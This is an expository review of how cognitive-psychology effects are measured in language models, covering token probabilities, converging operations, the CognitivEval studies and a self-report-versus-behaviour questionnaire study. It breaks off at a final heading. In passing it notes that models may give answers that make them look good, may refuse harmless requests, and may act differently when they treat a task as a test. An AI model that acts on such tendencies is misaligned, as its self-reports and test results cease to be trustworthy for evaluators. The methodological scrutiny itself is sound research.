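# Converging evidence from several measures in claims about cognitive effects in language models

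## What is a cognitive effect in a language model, and what can be measured?

A cognitive effect is a systematic difference in responses between the conditions of an experiment, of a kind that psychologists first described in people. In priming, for example, people recognise "nurse" as a word faster when they have just read "doctor" than when they have just read "bread". In anchoring, a number that someone has just seen, even an irrelevant one, pulls their next estimate towards it. Researchers have recently run similar experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Using the name of a human effect for a pattern in a model's responses does not imply that the model thinks, or that the pattern arises in the same way as it does in a person.

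Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for five effects in GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. To test for priming, they showed the model either an associated or an unrelated word, then asked whether a string of letters could form a word. For four-letter words, in one wording, the model's confidence in the right answer (a share of probability between 0 and 1) averaged .56 after an unrelated word and .76 after an associated one. They reported finding priming and three effects concerning size and number, but not anchoring.

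### Three claims of rising strength

A gap of .20 shows at least that the output differs between two conditions for this model, this prompt wording and these test words. That claim needs little more than enough trials to rule out chance.

A stronger claim is that the difference generalises to other tasks and wordings meant to measure the same construct. A construct is the unobserved property that a measure should capture, such as inhibition, the capacity to hold back a wrong response. GPT-3's results were mixed. When Shaki and colleagues wrote the first word on a line of its own, without presenting it as a word or as an answer to a question, priming disappeared, and for four-letter words it reversed (.79 after an unrelated word, .74 after an associated one). They also tested the distance effect, in which people compare two things faster the further apart they are in size. GPT-3's confidence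 rose with distance for animals and numbers but not for letters of the alphabet, and for months the effect reversed, with more confidence about neighbouring months than distant ones. These results are consistent with a claim about comparisons of size, but not with one about comparison in general.

The strongest claim is that the effect has a similar cause in models and humans. Psychologists usually attribute the distance effect to a "mental number line" on which near points are harder to tell apart, and Shaki and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 has something similar. For priming, they also allow a simpler explanation, that associated words often follow one another in ordinary text, so a model trained on text handles them better. Both explanations of priming predict higher confidence after an associated word, so the confidence scores cannot be used to tell which is right. The textbook *Agentic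 Large Language Models* (2026) is similarly cautious about tests borrowed from psychology, saying that where models answer as people do, nobody yet knows how far the mechanisms overlap.

Even the behaviour of models and people may match less closely than a shared effect suggests. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). In one task, the 2-back, the participant judges whether each letter matches the letter two places earlier. Both people and models tend to accept lures, letters that match a nearby but wrong position, more often than ordinary wrong letters. But the models did the task quite differently, accepting about 33% of the ordinary wrong letters, compared with 7% for people.

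*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) arranges the field's claims in a similar hierarchy and sets out what each level requires. Describing a model's behaviour in psychological terms requires reliable measures and clean experimental controls. Claiming that the model simulates people also requires a match with human data that holds across different prompts and tasks. Using a model to learn about human cognition requires evidence about the model's internal computation, not just answers that resemble people's.

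### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens, where "all" gets a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

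There is more than one way to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the toy model would write "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax, and lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding by favouring the most probable token. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95. The model's original scores are the same in every case, but two experimenters can get different text from the same model and prompt because they chose different settings.

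The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If the first of two tokens has probability .5 and the second has probability .2 given the first, the whole string has probability .1. With hundreds of tokens, such products become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier chapter of the same textbook. In this example, the natural logarithms are −0.69 and −1.61, which add up to −2.30. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable string.

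Long strings nearly always have lower probabilities than short ones, which makes raw totals hard to compare. Perplexity corrects for length. It is *e* raised to the negative of the average log probability per token. The two-token answer has an average of −1.15 and a perplexity of about 3.2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among roughly three tokens. Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that split text the same way.

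None of these numbers is a degree of belief. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the probability is that of a particular token coming next, and a false statement can be a very plausible continuation.

The kind of model affects both what can be measured and the results. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. They then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually on people's preferences between answers. Reasoning models write out their working before the answer, often over thousands of tokens. In a model that answers directly, an experimenter can read the probabilities at the first token of the reply. In a reasoning model, the answer token comes only after the working, and its probability depends on what the working contained.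 Of the 32 models that passed a minimum standard on the 2-back task of Hou and colleagues, only the panel's three reasoning models reached a balanced accuracy of .80.

### Reaction times, and why models offer no direct equivalent

Psychologists found most cognitive effects by timing people. In many of the classic tasks people make few errors, so accuracy has little room to vary. In the flanker task, a typical example, people respond to the centre letter of a string and ignore the letters on either side. Even when those letters indicate the opposite response, people are right about 93 to 96% of the time, according to the human studies that *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) cites. But they respond more slowly, and most analyses of the task use that delay.

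*Timing the Brain* (Posner, 2005) traces the reasoning behind such measurements to Franciscus Donders, who in 1868 timed people's reactions to a single unvarying signal and subtracted that from the time they needed when either of two signals might come. The difference was the time it takes to tell the two signals apart. In a later experiment, people judged whether a digit was above or below five. The way the digit was written, its distance from five and the hand used to respond each changed the reaction time, and these effects were additive, which suggests that reading, comparing and responding happen in sequence. Posner also notes that reaction time alone was not enough to work out the processes behind it. It became much more informative once researchers combined it with recordings of brain activity.

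A language model's response time has no such link to the difficulty of a decision. Shaki and colleagues point out that GPT-3's response time depended on the length of the prompt, regardless of its content. In current models, response time depends largely on how much the model writes. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) reports that generation time grew almost linearly with the number of tokens, and that differences in hardware and software made clock time hard to reproduce. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), which timed four models on 433 questions in two languages, reports that wrong answers took longer than right ones in every model. This suggests that the delay partly reflects difficulty, although the timings also included overhead from the platform.

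For reasoning models, the number of reasoning tokens seems a better analogue of human reaction time, because it doesn't depend on the hardware. The evidence is mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared token counts with human reaction times item by item, controlling for item length, and found a clear relationship in GPT-OSS-120B, among other models tested. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) made a similar comparison on 50 items built from made-up words and found no general correspondence, although one model, o4-mini, used more tokens where people took longer. Token counts also depend heavily on the effort setting, which the user chooses. *Exstill* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answers to a mathematics contest grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens when its effort setting went from 25 to 100. Token counts can still be compared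 between conditions at the same setting, but it is unsettled what they measure.

So researchers often use the model's probabilities instead. Shaki and colleagues compare their confidence score to a person's error rate, which psychologists traditionally report alongside reaction time. The score is a proxy for difficulty and does not measure time.

### An invented flanker experiment

The following numbers are invented to show how the choice of measure can decide the result. The rules come from the flanker task in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, on which real models made many errors. The prompt instructs the model to respond to the centre letter of a string and ignore the rest. If the centre letter is X or C, the answer is A. If it is B or V, the answer is L. In XXCXX, every letter goes with A. In BBCBB, the right answer is still A, but the four surrounding letters go with L.

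| String | Probability of A (correct) | Probability of L | All other tokens | Greedy answer | Normalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXCXX | .93 | .02 | .05 | A | .98 |
| BBCBB | .55 | .40 | .05 | A | .58 |

Under greedy decoding, the model writes A both times. Researchers who scored only the text would find perfect accuracy in both conditions and conclude that the surrounding letters make no difference.

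Normalised confidence is the probability of the correct answer divided by the summed probability of all allowed answers. For XXCXX that is .93 / (.93 + .02), or .98. For BBCBB it is .55 / (.55 + .40), or .58. The division excludes the .05 that went to non-answer tokens, such as the first word of a full sentence, so a model's tendency to start replies that way does not lower its measured confidence about the letters. By this measure, the surrounding letters have a large effect.

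The written A is an explicit output, which is any text the model produces. It can be a choice, a rating, a free answer or the model's description of itself. The .58 is an implicit signal, a quantity that the researcher reads from the model's computation instead of its text. "Implicit" here refers only to where the number comes from, not to unconscious attitudes.

The text would have revealed the difference if the experimenter had sampled answers at a nonzero temperature. Of a hundred answers to BBCBB sampled at temperature 1, about 55 would be A and 40 would be L. At temperature 0.5, the ratio of A to L would be roughly 65 to 35, and with greedy decoding L would never appear. These counts estimate the distribution already given in the table, so they would not be separate evidence.

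*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a real case close to the invented one. It gave a colour task to 13 models that take images as well as text. On conflicting items, twelve of the models gave the correct token a higher probability when the previous item was also conflicting than when it was conflict-free. One of the twelve, Qwen2.5 VL 32B, had 100% accuracy in every condition, so its answers alone would not have shown this difference. The pattern reversed in the thirteenth, a larger model of the same family that also had 100% accuracy, perhaps because the task had become too easy for it. Probabilities can also reach a ceiling, and Shaki and colleagues had to put spaces between the letters of their words to keep GPT-3 from giving all its answers probabilities near 1.

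The drop from .98 to .58 would show little more than that the output differs between the two strings. The .40 on L might mean that the surrounding B's interfere with a rule the model otherwise applies, roughly what a psychologist would call weak inhibition. It might equally mean that the model never reliably followed the instruction about the centre letter, and that its probability is split between that rule and a simpler one, such as going by the most common letter. Both explanations would produce the same two rows in the table.

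## Why is one measure weak evidence?

Psychologists have long faced this ambiguity because they can't observe a construct directly. They have to infer it from a score, which requires assumptions about the task, the materials and the scoring. In the flanker experiment, a researcher who interprets the drop in confidence as weak inhibition assumes that the model could tell which letter was in the centre, that it received each letter as a separate token, and that the scoring rule didn't penalise replies for starting with "The answer is". *Strong Memory, Weak Control* checked the tokenisation for its own strings. If any of these assumptions is false, the score may mean something else, and the researcher can't tell this from the score alone.

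*Using Operational Definitions in Research* (Slife, Wright and Yanchar, 2016) argues that nobody can measure the relation between a construct and the procedure used to measure it. Researchers have to defend that relation by argument and by comparing the results of several procedures.

### Converging operations

For a time, many psychologists hoped to close the gap between a concept and its measure by defining the concept as the measure. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman had written that a concept is synonymous with the operations that measure it. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* describes Bridgman's main example, length. People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to a star by triangulation, and Bridgman held that these are two concepts unless someone shows that the procedures give similar results in similar circumstances. Psychologists took up the idea in the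 1930s. On the strictest reading, "inhibition" is another name for a flanker score. The score then measures inhibition by definition, but a claim about inhibition predicts nothing about any other task.

Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen proposed converging operations in *Operationism and the Concept of Perception* (1956). These are two or more experimental procedures that together allow a researcher to choose between rival explanations of a result. In one of their examples, an experimenter flashes words on a screen, and people need a longer exposure to report a taboo word than an ordinary one. They may see the taboo word less readily, or they may see it and hesitate to say it aloud. Repeating the experiment with more people would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same result.

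Garner and colleagues suggested changing the response, so that people say an ordinary word when they see a taboo one, and the reverse. If taboo words are harder to see, they will still need the longer exposure, but if they are harder to say, the ordinary words will need it instead, because they now require a taboo reply. Nine years later Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, was still discussing experiments that tried to separate the two explanations.

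The same strategy suits any subject whose reports are unavailable or hard to trust. *Converging operations revisited* (Proffitt and Bertenthal, 1990) recommends it for research on infants, who cannot say what they see. For the flanker result, a converging operation might be asking the model to copy the centre letter. If the model copies B from BBCBB, it probably never found the centre. If it copies C but still answers L, it can find the centre, so its error has some other source.

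Agreement between measures can mislead too. In *Operationism again*, Green imagines a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. The match means nothing, because no single property produces both readings. Two measures of a language model likewise support a claim about a construct only if we have some reason to expect that construct to affect both.

### Construct, method and noise

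A simple equation makes the problem more precise:

score = construct + method + noise

The method term covers the effects of how something is measured, such as the wording of the prompt or the need to find the centre of a string. Differences in scores that arise from it are called method variance. Noise is chance variation between trials. Running more trials reduces the noise but not the other two terms, which affect the score in the same direction every time. Language models may produce hardly any noise to begin with, since the same prompt gives practically the same answer on every run under greedy decoding. An experimenter can therefore measure a score very precisely without knowing how much of it comes from the method.

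Suppose that researchers give a flanker test to many models, and the variance of the scores (a measure of their spread) is 100. Real differences in inhibition contribute 40, differences in how well the models locate the centre of a string contribute another 40, and noise contributes 20. The researchers then repeat the test with new strings. If the three parts are unrelated, the two sets of scores will correlate at (40 + 40) / 100, or .80. This correlation doesn't show that the test measures inhibition, because it would also be .80 if inhibition contributed nothing, locating the centre contributed 80, and noise contributed 20.

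Suppose a second test of inhibition has the same 40–40–20 split but doesn't involve finding the centre of anything. The two tests share only the construct, so they correlate at 40 / 100, or .40. If inhibition contributed nothing to the first test, the correlation would be zero. As long as the two methods are unrelated, the correlation can therefore show whether inhibition contributes to the first test, which scores on that test alone can't show.

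Comparing two conditions removes some of the method's influence on the result. If a model favours the letter A, it will do so for matching and conflicting strings alike, so the bias largely cancels as long as A is correct equally often in both. The comparison does not remove the effect of trouble finding the central letter. A model that responds to the wrong letter still answers correctly on the matching string XXCXX but makes an error on the conflicting string BBCBB.

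### Where single measures go wrong

Prompt wording is the most familiar source of method variance in language models. People do much the same thing whether they read "respond to the middle letter" or "focus on the letter in the centre", but a model computes a new output distribution whenever the wording changes, even by a colon or line break. For example, GPT-3 showed a priming effect with one prompt but not with another. Results from a single prompt therefore cannot establish whether an effect is a property of the model or of that prompt.

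Famous tests may also have appeared in the model's training data. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023) gave ChatGPT the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that psychologists use to assess planning, and reported "compelling evidence for the potential development of executive functions", the abilities people use to steer their behaviour towards a goal. But textbooks and programming courses have printed the puzzle's solution for decades, so correct moves might come from planning or from recall of the training data. New materials, such as a random string of digits or a puzzle whose rules the researcher has just changed, can help separate the two because recalling the training data is of little use with them.

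A test can also be too easy to reveal a weakness. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) used the Stroop task in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*. In this task, the participant names the ink colour of a word and ignores the word itself, so the correct answer for "red" in blue ink is "blue". GPT-4o scored 91% on very short lists but 15% on lists of 40 words, according to Neuroscience News. Researchers who tested only the short lists would have concluded that the model copes well with conflict between a word and its ink colour.

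To name the thirtieth colour in a long list, a model must also keep its place, which has little to do with ignoring words. The fall in accuracy on the long lists is therefore evidence about inhibition only to the extent that it exceeds the fall on equally long lists without conflict. These extra demands can affect small models most, and they are easy to overlook because people handle them without effort.

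Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this one task that the attention architecture behind current models lacks executive control. Patel explained in PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* that the team wanted a canonical attention task. That is a good reason to start with Stroop's colour-naming task, but a claim about an architecture needs other tasks as well. Results from a single puzzle had earlier suggested the opposite, that executive functions were developing in language models.

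The choice of models limits a claim in the same way. *Artificial Neuropsychology* acknowledges that it tested only ChatGPT and that its results may not hold for other models. *Position* (2026), an essay on memory and general AI, uses a set of illustrative failures, several of them by ChatGPT-5, to infer that language models lack explicit memory, the kind that people can consciously recall. It adds that a model would not have explicit memory just because it could solve these examples. On that reasoning, the examples can hardly test the claim, because a model's success on them would barely count against it.

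### CognitivEval

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) give the most direct statement of the principle of converging evidence for language models in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They argue that a single experiment is relatively weak evidence because its result may be an artefact of the task, the materials or the assumptions behind them. Consistent results from different tasks and measures are more convincing. Their software, CognitivEval, partly applies this principle by varying the prompt and recording two measures.

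For each task, they had GPT-4o paraphrase one set of instructions twice. They combined the three wordings with ten layouts that differ in punctuation, spacing and capitals (one begins a line with "Item:", another with "ITEM-"), which makes 30 prompts. The first measure is accuracy. The second is the probability of the correct answer, or its perplexity when the answer is several tokens long. They tested a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned open model from each of three families: Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion).

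The flanker task was one of five. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant matches each card to one of four options by colour, shape or number. The experimenter says only whether each choice was right, and changes the rule without warning. In digit span tasks, the participant repeats a series of digits in order or backwards. The Deese-Roediger-McDermott task uses lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", that leave out the obvious theme word, here "sleep". People often remember seeing the missing word.

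| Task | Intended construct | People | The six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, conflicting strings | Attentional control | 93–96% correct | About 40–60% correct |
| Card sorting | Cognitive flexibility | 70–80% correct | 27–44% correct |
| Digits forwards | Short-term memory | 7 digits | Over 50 digits |
| Digits backwards | Working memory | 5 digits | 11–20 digits for most models |
| Missing theme words | False memory | 30% correct in the main text, 63% in the appendix | 68–100% correct |

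De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models have strong short-term memory and weak executive function. On the flanker task, accuracy was near perfect when all the letters agreed but 40 to 60% on conflicting strings, about what guessing between two answers would give. The second measure, the probability of the correct letter, also tended to be lower on conflicting strings when the models answered correctly, so the conflict affected those answers too. This measure doesn't explain the effect, and de Langis and colleagues leave open whether the models have trouble with inhibition or with the concept of the centre.

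Perplexity was more informative than accuracy in one case. Qwen2-7B was equally accurate at reversing 15, 20 and 30 digits, but the perplexity of the correct sequence was higher at 30. Accuracy had probably already reached zero at 15 digits, because *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, a later version of the same paper, gives this model's accuracy at that length as .00. Perplexity can keep rising as the correct answer becomes less likely, even after accuracy has reached zero.

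The word-list results are hard to interpret without a control condition. Qwen2-7B correctly rejected only 68.3% of the missing theme words, the lowest figure of the six, but it also rejected only 67.2% of unrelated words. It apparently tended to answer that a word had been on the list whether or not the word fit the theme. Without the figure for unrelated words, its result would look like a strong false memory. Gemma 2 9B is a better candidate for the human effect because it rejected 100% of unrelated words but only 79.8% of theme words.

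The larger models made almost no errors on these lists. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models encode a list far more reliably than human short-term memory does. Memorisation is another possibility, since the lists come from a published paper and may appear in the training data together with an explanation of the trap. The digit strings were random, so that concern does not apply to them.

Accuracy varied with the prompt on every task except the easiest, repeating digits in order, and varied most on the flanker and card-sorting tasks. The prompt could also change which model scored higher. When Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at least 10 percentage points under one prompt, there was a .16 probability that another prompt would reverse the ranking, again by at least 10 points. A researcher who used only one prompt could therefore find a clear difference that another prompt would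 contradict.

Using thirty prompts does not protect against an error they all share. In the printed instructions for card sorting, the example for the number rule matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is correct under the shape rule. Both paraphrases repeat the error. If the models saw these instructions, averaging over the prompts would not have removed the error's effect on the score.

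CognitivEval doesn't always meet its own standard either. It compares accuracy and probability closely only for the flanker task and backward digits, and reports accuracy alone for card sorting and the word lists. Claims about attentional control and about cognitive flexibility still rest on one task each. The experiments left out proprietary and reasoning models, partly because measuring probability requires the model's scores at particular points in its answer. De Langis and colleagues also excluded reasoning because the human versions of these tasks leave little time to deliberate. The results therefore describe six open models from 2024, all far behind current ones, that answered without writing out any reasoning.

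### What changed in the later version

*Strong Memory, Weak Control*, the conference version, which appeared in March 2026, keeps the six models and the 30-prompt design but changes several tasks. It drops the word lists, the perplexity results and the analysis of reversed rankings, and reports probabilities only for the flanker task. It also tests working memory much more broadly and adds reasoning models.

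A study using only one of these tests could have put the six models slightly below people or far above them, depending on the test. On the 2-back task, the models scored between .68 and .89, against about .91 for people. Two other tests require the participant to remember items while checking sums (operation span) or judging whether sentences make sense (reading span). The models scored .92 to .99 on operation span and .66 to .98 on reading span, while people score around .53 and .48. The order of the models also changed between tests: Qwen2-7B was the best of the six on 2-back, but the worst on reading span and on reversing 15 digits. Either these tasks do not measure one common ability in language models, or the methods strongly affect the scores.

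Card sorting is an even clearer example, because the diagnosis changed while the overall result did not. In the first version, between 31 and 50% of all responses followed the previous rule instead of the current one. These perseverative errors suggest difficulty in letting go of a rule, and for every model they were at least as common as other errors. The later version used new instructions, closer to those that people receive, and asked the models to name their sorting principle. Accuracy was again low, at 12 to 32%, but perseverative errors fell to between 2 and 9% of responses and other errors rose to at least 60%. The later paper concludes that the models mostly failed to learn the rule in the first place. The new instructions had a correct example for the number rule, so the earlier misprint is unlikely to explain most of the low accuracy.

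Advice in the prompt affected models differently. With the human-like instructions, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2-72B were nearly equal, at .31 and .32. When the instructions included a strategy and were organized under headings, Gemma fell to .20 and Qwen rose to .52.

The flanker result depended heavily on whether the model could write out its reasoning. Accuracy on conflicting strings rose from .471 for Llama 3.1 8B to .910 for a reasoning version of it, and from .638 to .985 for a larger Qwen model. Reasoning gave no comparable gain in card sorting, where the best result with reasoning was .53, against .77 for healthy adults. People also take longer to respond when the letters conflict, but the reasoning models wrote just as much when every letter agreed.

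In one passage of that working, a model wrote that the middle letter might be the third in the sequence and not the exact centre. This is wrong for any string longer than five letters, and the strings had up to eleven. A single passage is weak evidence, and written working may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the passage makes the less psychological explanation harder to dismiss, and neither version of the paper reports a test in which the models only had to name the centre letter.

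## What can a model's explicit answers show?

The flanker task allows only two answers, A and L, so scoring the model's text takes no judgment. Most explicit outputs need more interpretation. Researchers ask models to choose between options, judge statements, give ratings, write freely, describe themselves or carry out tasks, and each format distorts the score differently.

### How text becomes a score

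In a forced choice, the model picks one of several listed options, and the score is how often it picks a certain kind of option. Models can favour a position in the list, such as the first, so careful researchers shuffle the options on every trial. The model may still favour that position, but across trials this no longer helps one answer more than another.

The share also has to differ from what guessing would produce. Durmus and colleagues compared an early Claude model's poll answers with those of people in many countries, and concluded that Claude's were closest to those of Western and South American populations. Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, re-examined this comparison by scoring an imaginary model that gives every option the same probability, whatever the question. Its average similarity to the countries was .664, against .659 for Claude,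 and it matched more than half of them better than Claude did. Claude was probably not guessing, since its scores didn't depend on the number of options as a guesser's would, but similarity scores no higher than a guesser's are poor evidence of a political outlook.

In a yes/no judgment, the model answers a question such as whether a word was on a list. The main distortion in these judgments is a tendency to answer yes (or no) whatever the question, so the false-memory test needed unrelated words as a control.

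Ratings have a similar problem, because models tend to agree with statements. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites a test of three models in which this bias reached 1.5 points on a personality questionnaire. The usual remedy is to word about half the statements in the opposite direction and reverse their scores, so that on a five-point scale a rating of *x* becomes 6 − *x*. A model that answers 4 to everything then scores 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, which average to a neutral 3. Reversal does not correct a tendency to give answers that make the model look good. Contreras cites evidence that this tendency grows as a model answers more questions in one conversation, which is a reason to start a new conversation for each item.

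A program then has to find the rating in the reply. Contreras asked for a fixed format and, when a model ignored it, took the last valid number in the text. Taking the first would turn "On a scale from 1 to 5, I choose 4" into a score of 1. Refusals need their own category, because a model may refuse mainly the sensitive items, and leaving those out changes the average. In this study, each model refused in fewer than 0.1% of its replies, but Contreras cites refusal rates near 30% for standard human questionnaires.

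Free-text answers are closer to how people use chatbots but much harder to score. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) let models answer multiple-choice questions in their own words. Their program scored each option by whether the reply contained phrases resembling it and whether the nearby words were positive or negative, then counted the highest-scoring option as the answer. This method can pick the wrong option when a model discusses one at length before choosing another.

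Counting words can be badly misleading. Contreras counted typical refusal phrases as a measure of caution, but human raters tended to find the models that used more of them *less* cautious (a correlation of −.42). Ratings can be distorted too. When other language models judged how wordy a model was, their ratings correlated closely with the word count (.87), while human ratings correlated with it less (.44).

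Self-description usually takes the form of a rating, so it is subject to the same biases. Interpreting it also requires assuming that the model's answer reflects what the model does. Pikuliak describes ChatGPT rating the statement "You regularly make new friends" as 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree). The questionnaire counts this answer as slightly introverted, although ChatGPT does not make friends at all. Models may produce whatever answer seems to fit the prompt, and their developers train them in how to talk about themselves.

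Finally, a researcher can give the model a task and record what it does. This avoids relying on the model's account of itself, but someone has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of steps count as the behaviour being studied. The model may also act differently if it treats the task as a test.

### Why one answer is not enough

As in the flanker example, greedy decoding returns only the most probable answer, even if another is almost as probable. Repeated sampling shows how often the model gives each answer.

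In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit in sets of 30 separate conversations, and it chose 7 about 70% of the time. A single answer would most likely have been 7, and would not have shown how often the model chooses other digits. Even 30 answers give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* independent answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 8 percentage points for *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 30. With 30 answers in each of two conditions, a difference of 10 points between them could easily be due to chance.

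The answers also have to be independent. When Vo and colleagues repeated the question 30 times within one conversation, GPT-4o could see its earlier answers and chose each digit about 10% of the time. On questions that asked for a preference, its favourite answer's share fell less, from 89% to 68% on average. Vo and colleagues use such differences to distinguish a bias towards an answer from a real preference. But the 30 replies in one conversation are the wrong sample for measuring how a model answers a question the first time.

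For short answers, repeated sampling and token probabilities are nearly interchangeable. In Contreras's study, token probabilities were available for seven of the models, and ratings averaged over 30 samples correlated at .999 with ratings computed directly from those probabilities.

### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper and colleagues show how much a researcher can do with one kind of explicit output. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 templates for everyday decisions, covering eight biases. Besides anchoring, these included framing (being swayed by how a statistic is worded), availability (judging risk by how easily an example comes to mind) and representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype). A program filled the blanks in each template in 25 ways and presented every version at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. The team tested 45 models, 20 of them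 at several temperatures, and collected one response to each prompt for every combination of model and temperature, for a total of 2,887,500 responses.

Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. Results for single biases varied far more. Gemma 2 27B gave practically no biased answers in the confirmation scenarios, which test whether a model favours evidence for what the user already believes. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave biased answers in 87% of the framing scenarios. Larger models generally did better, although most of the improvement came below 32 billion parameters.

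The study collected enough responses that sampling noise cannot explain the larger differences between models. Biased answers turned up in all 45 models, so they cannot be peculiar to one company's models. More detailed prompts reduced some biases but worsened overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances.

The number of responses is less impressive for any single bias, because each bias is tested with 20 to 40 templates. The 25 versions of a template differ only in names and numbers, so they are not 25 independent scenarios. If a template tests something other than the intended bias, so do all its versions.

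One of the paper's illustrations has this problem. A player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count the safe choice as a bias against losses. But someone who dislikes any risk would also take the 100 coins. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by offering a second gamble with the same average and no possible loss.

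The scoring also makes the percentages hard to interpret. A model that picks at random between a biased and an unbiased option will look biased half the time, so the 57.3% for the smallest Qwen model may largely reflect random choice. The program sorted answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and the final score counts only the biased ones against a model, so a model that often gives unrelated answers can appear resistant to bias.

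More fundamentally, the percentages measure how often answers count as biased, not how much that rate differs between conditions. In the paper's example of anchoring, the prompt mentions 130,000 travellers on Florida's interstates and then asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, since the true figure is over 20 million. A model that simply doesn't know Florida's population might give the same answer without having seen the first number. Asking the question with and without that number would show how much the anchor contributes, which another million responses to the original prompts could not do.

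### Self-description and behaviour

Earlier studies had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, possibly because the questionnaires ask about human traits. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times in spring 2026, each time in a new conversation.

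Contreras then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, and found five groups among the rated statements. Contreras named them responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (refusing and being cautious), boldness (being original and opinionated) and verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers). The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks, since items within each group agreed closely and the same groups appeared in both halves of the data.

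To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three language models rated the replies for all five traits, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description with human ratings | Self-description with judge models | Human ratings with judge models |
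|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judge models agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to those ratings. Guardedness is the clearest example because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. The match was closest for verbosity, but even there, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of only .12 with the word count of their replies.

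With only 25 models, the separate correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The mean correlation is more precise, and the upper end of its interval is only .18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this low mean, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 or more.

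It is less clear that self-description itself causes the gap between questionnaire and behaviour. In the scenario items, which Contreras wrote for the same traits as the rated statements, the models had to say which response they would be most likely to give. Yet the models' ranking on one type of item was unrelated to their ranking on the other, with an average correlation of −.07, even though both types drew explicit answers about the model's own behaviour from the same models in the same week. If changing the question format is enough to reorder the models, the format may also explain some of the gap between questionnaire and behaviour, a possibility Contreras acknowledges.

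The result for responsiveness is a reason for caution about using one model to check another. The models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judge models' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings, so a researcher who had only the judges' ratings might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = .04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). If it is real, self-descriptions and judges' ratings share something that human ratings lack, perhaps because both reflect a similar idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Contreras found that length, formatting and exclamation marks did not account for the difference.

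### What a model answers and what it does

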